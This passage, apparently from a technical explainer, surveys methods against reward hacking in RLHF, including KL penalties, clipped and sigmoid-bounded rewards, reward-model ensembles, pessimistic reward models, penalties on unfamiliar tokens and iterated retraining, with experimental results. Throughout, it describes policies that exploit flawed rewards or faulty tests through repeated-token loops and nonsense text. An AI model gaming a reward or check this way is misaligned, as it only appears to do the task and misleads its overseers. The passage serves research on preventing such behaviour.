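The penalty can also be large for reasoning models, which write long solutions. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.05, the penalty is then 5 points, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Some experiments with learned rewards also set β to 0, including most of those by Gao and colleagues and the main PPO runs by Wen and colleagues. These experiments were meant to measure how policies go wrong under imperfect rewards, and they had gold reward models to detect it. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold reward rose before it fell, so training without a KL penalty doesn't ruin a policy immediately. An ordinary project, though, has no gold reward model to show when the decline begins.

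Automatic checkers also have flaws, and a policy that finds a way to pass a faulty test can exploit it as readily as a flaw in a learned reward. The case for β = 0 therefore depends on how hard the reward is to exploit. A network trained on a limited set of human comparisons is usually much easier to exploit than a program that checks a number.

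## Bounding, discounting and retraining the reward

When no KL coefficient gives a good policy, engineers can instead cap the reward, lower it where the reward model seems unreliable, or retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Some of these methods correct only the scale of the scores, while others can also change which response ranks higher.

### Capping the score

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested a cap that standardises each score and then clips it:

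$$\tilde r(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \bar r}{s},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right),$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a repeated token scores 5 standard deviations above the average response. With $\delta = 0.3$, one of the limits tested, its reward falls from 5 to 0.3. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, about 38% of ordinary responses also earn 0.3, so the repeated token has no lead over them.

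That lead can return as the policy changes. If the policy's average score rises by one standard deviation, the cap rises too, and many responses that used to tie with the repeated token score below it again. This may be why the clipped runs kept drifting towards collapse.

Clipping also discards information. At $\delta = 0.3$, about 76% of ordinary responses hit a limit, so the reward for most of them shows only whether they are above or below average. Looser limits keep more detail, but they also let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later in training. The researchers caution that these higher rewards don't mean better responses. Dividing by the standard deviation without clipping made no real difference to training.

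"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" recommends clipping the reward loosely and then applying a KL penalty. Training with its full recipe, PPO-max, stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts testing harmlessness, annotators preferred PPO-max's responses 62% of the time and the starting model's 5%. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. PPO-max changes several other parts of training, so these results don't isolate the effect of clipping.

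### A fixed point of comparison

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a cap that doesn't move with the policy. They compare each response with $M$ responses from the reference model to the same prompt, and pass each difference in score through the sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

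This is the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference model's, hence the name preference as reward (PAR). The default was ten reference responses per prompt, but using one worked about as well, while using none worked much worse.

A response that scores the same as the reference response earns 0.5, and no response can earn more than 1. A response that repeats one token can therefore earn at most 0.5 more than an average response, however high its original score. The table applies this to the earlier loop of 100 identical tokens, which is 16.1 nats from the reference model. The last two columns give the KL coefficient below which the loop would dominate the optimal policy.

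| Loop's original lead | Lead under PAR | Critical β, original reward | Critical β, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 3.1 | 0.031 |

Some of this protection has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, because the sigmoid shrinks small reward gaps about fourfold. The cap itself adds protection by shrinking large gaps more. A lead of 5 shrinks tenfold, and a lead of 50 shrinks a hundredfold.

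PAR limits an exaggerated scale but can't correct a wrong ranking, because the sigmoid never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt. It also shrinks the differences in reward between good responses. Leads of 3 and 5 over the reference response become rewards of 0.953 and 0.993. At β = 0.05, the original gap of 2 would multiply the odds of the better response by about $2 \times 10^{17}$ in the optimal policy, while the PAR gap multiplies them by 2.3. An overconfident reward model puts more responses on the flat part of the sigmoid, where these differences nearly disappear.

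In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. DeepSeek-V3 compared its responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-corrected win rates for some of the methods, after one pass through the prompts and at the best checkpoint during that pass. The researchers chose the best checkpoint on a separate test set, so its win rate in the table can be lower than the final one.

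| Method | End of one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

All the methods did about equally well at their best checkpoints, but with PAR it mattered much less than with plain PPO when training stopped. PAR kept its win rate through a second pass of training, while weight averaging and minimum–maximum rescaling did not. The plain PPO policy ended up writing nonsense, such as "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens" when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace.

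The differences between high scores that the sigmoid removes probably mattered little here. The reward model's predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score lead of 1.4. Beyond that, the actual win rate fell. The sigmoid would remove more useful information if the reward model stayed accurate at higher scores.

The experiment isn't a fair test against a tuned KL penalty. The main comparison used a coefficient of 0.005 throughout, so for plain PPO one point of reward offset 200 nats of KL divergence. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, but they report no such sweep for the main baselines. The shared coefficient also penalised PAR's policy at least four times as heavily relative to its reward. The policy sampled only from its 50 most likely tokens,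 which can distort the KL estimate.

Even with PAR, a KL coefficient of 0.005 is too weak to keep the loop out of the optimal policy, since a reward lead of 0.5 offsets the penalty on 100 nats of KL divergence. PAR's benefit must therefore come at least partly from how training proceeds. Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards make the value model's predictions unreliable, which makes updates erratic. In support of this, they saw no reward hacking with GRPO, which has no value model. They also prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of returns, but the proof requires a discount factor below 1, and their experiments used 1. They expect reward hacking to appear if training runs long enough.

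### Penalising disagreement

A cap treats a well-supported score and a lucky guess alike. If several reward models score the same response, their disagreement gives some indication of which scores are guesses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ from such an ensemble:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{unc}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

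The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, weighted by $\lambda$. In the invented example below, $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Loop that one model overrates | 1, 2, 2, 3, 9 | 3.4 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Loop that every model overrates | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

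When only one model in an ensemble wrongly scores a response above the ordinary one, taking the lowest score or penalising variance ranks the ordinary response first again. An ensemble can therefore correct ranking errors that arise by chance in individual models, but not errors that all its members share. If every member exaggerates the gaps between scores in the same way, the ensemble does too. The members also need a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. Without one, the lowest score may come from whichever model generally gives the lowest scores.

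Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five small reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their initial scoring layer and the order of the examples.

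Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation in PPO but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it at no noticeable cost. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy then gained much less gold reward. (The improvements of up to about 75% that the paper reports are for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses, and not for PPO.)

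For the main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose each method's KL coefficient separately, by its final gold reward, which made their KL baseline fairer than the one in the PAR experiment. At every coefficient they tried, the cautious ensembles matched or beat the average single reward model, and the advantage was largest when the penalty was small. But they judged the runs after a fixed 3,000 steps, so a single-model run stopped at its peak might have scored higher than the results they reported. They also trained the reward models for five epochs, long enough for each to memorise different noise, and an ensemble is good at cancelling that kind of error.

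Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that reward models trained on the same data could disagree about a policy, so that optimising for one didn't raise another's score. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members were pretrained separately. But some forms of reward hacking survived even then, because every member made similar mistakes. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, which takes less compute to train but produces a weaker ensemble.

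*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalises this. As the ensemble grows, the resulting policy converges to the one that the gold reward would produce, provided the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, it converges instead to the policy that the biased reward would produce. The repeated backticks that the StackLLaMA team saw look like a case of shared bias, since five reward models trained on the same users' votes would probably all have learned to favour code.

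### Lowering unsupported scores

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for overrated responses and train the reward model to score them lower. (This is not the group that measured repetition loops.) Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step it draws 64 responses to a prompt from the starting policy and picks the one with the highest score, $y_{\text{top}}$. It then updates the reward model to minimise

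$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{top}}) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a response from the reference policy and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the labelled comparisons. The first term pushes the top score down. The second resists when people's choices support that score. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 10.

In a simplified case, the top response and the reference response are also a labelled pair, and a share $p$ of labels favour the top one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

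$$\sigma(\Delta) = p - \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

With $p = 0.75$, the gap settles at 0.62 instead of the correct 1.10. With a single label ($p = 1$), it settles at 2.20 instead of growing without limit. If no labels support the top response, its score keeps falling until another response ranks first. PET can therefore correct both scale and ranking, but it also understates preferences that the data support.

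However, the search rarely finds very unlikely responses. A response with a one-in-a-million probability would appear among 64 samples for only about one prompt in 15,600. PET can lower the score of such a response only if what the reward model learns from more common mistakes generalizes to it.

Xu and colleagues tested this by training 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts. A Qwen model judged the summaries against human-written ones.

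| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the pessimistic reward model, PPO did better without the penalty than with it. The policy moved 114 nats from the reference model without collapsing, so the lower scores evidently carried over to unfamiliar text. This is good evidence that a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself.

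This result is weak evidence that PET improves on a KL penalty. The ordinary reward model with a penalty came within 0.6 percentage points, and the comparison includes only one penalised run for each reward model, so a sweep could easily close the gap. PET had a clearer lead on a second task, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 98.3 there, against 91.8 for penalised PPO, but the score measures only positive sentiment, so a response that repeated the same praise might also do well. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers best-of-n sampling, not PPO, and it weakens exponentially as the range of the rewards grows.

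### Avoiding unfamiliar tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to keep the policy away from text that the reward model can't score reliably, without changing the scores themselves. Their reward model keeps its original next-token layer alongside the scoring layer, and they train both on the preference data. The same network can then score a response and estimate how likely each token in the response would be in that data.

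If the estimate for a token is below $10^{-4}$, the method counts the token as unsupported. The value model then learns to predict a fixed value of −15 for the text ending in that token, which is lower than any normal prediction. This lowers the token's advantage, so PPO makes the token less likely. Supported tokens keep their usual values, whereas a KL penalty also discourages changes within familiar text.

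The reward model was less reliable on unsupported text. Dai and colleagues paired responses from a PPO run with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. Two repeat runs gave similar differences. As over-optimisation set in, unsupported tokens became much more common under the older methods but stayed rare under the new one.

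The method is meant to make the reward model's ranking errors on unfamiliar text irrelevant. It doesn't correct the model's scale or ranking, so errors on familiar text remain. It may also fail to penalise repetition. In the earlier invented loop, the least likely token had a probability of 0.001, ten times the cut-off. If the reward model's next-token layer gave similar probabilities, the method would penalise none of the 100 tokens, whereas a KL penalty would at least apply to all 16.1 nats.

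With a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward models of three sizes, the method reached a higher gold reward than plain PPO, a KL penalty or either of the cautious ensembles. Dai and colleagues also ran the KL penalty with several coefficients, and those policies began to over-optimise at divergences where the new method was still improving. Several coefficients make a better baseline than a single arbitrary one, but they compared training curves and did not search for the best penalised policy.

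A further test used GPT-4o as the judge in place of the gold model. The researchers converted win rates between checkpoints into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1182 | 1164 |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
| Behaviour-supported method | 1225 | 1254 |

This test used no KL penalty. The starting model was rated 1178. The new method's final policy beat that model 61.5% of the time, while plain PPO ended slightly below where it began.

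### Retraining on the policy's output

The most direct way to fix errors on new text is to collect human judgements of that text, as Bai and colleagues recommended. When retrained on comparisons between a repeated token and a real answer, the reward model can learn both that the real answer is better and roughly by how much, which corrects its ranking and its scale.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how well retraining the reward model works over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

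In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time gave the best results. Gains shrank with each round and levelled off after about three. A little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

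Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same amount of data. This suggests that judging the policy's current output helps.

Averaging the scores or weights of the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest model. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, ensembles improved and nearly matched the results from pooled data.

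Restarting the policy mattered because a badly over-optimised policy rarely recovered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to lost entropy, which left the policy's outputs with too little variety for PPO to find something better. Starting partway between the previous policy's initial and final weights led to steady improvement, but the worst seeds still didn't recover.

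A collapsed policy is also a poor source of comparisons. If it writes a loop half the time, about 500 of 1,000 pairs of its responses set the loop against an ordinary response. At 99%, only about 20 do, and the rest mostly compare one loop with another. It therefore makes sense to collect new judgements before the collapse is complete, or to pair the policy's responses with ones from the starting model.

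All of these runs used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, so the penalty did almost nothing. Wolf and colleagues therefore show that retraining helps a nearly unrestrained policy. A well-chosen penalty might have prevented some of the first round's damage without any new labels, and retraining in later rounds might then have helped less.
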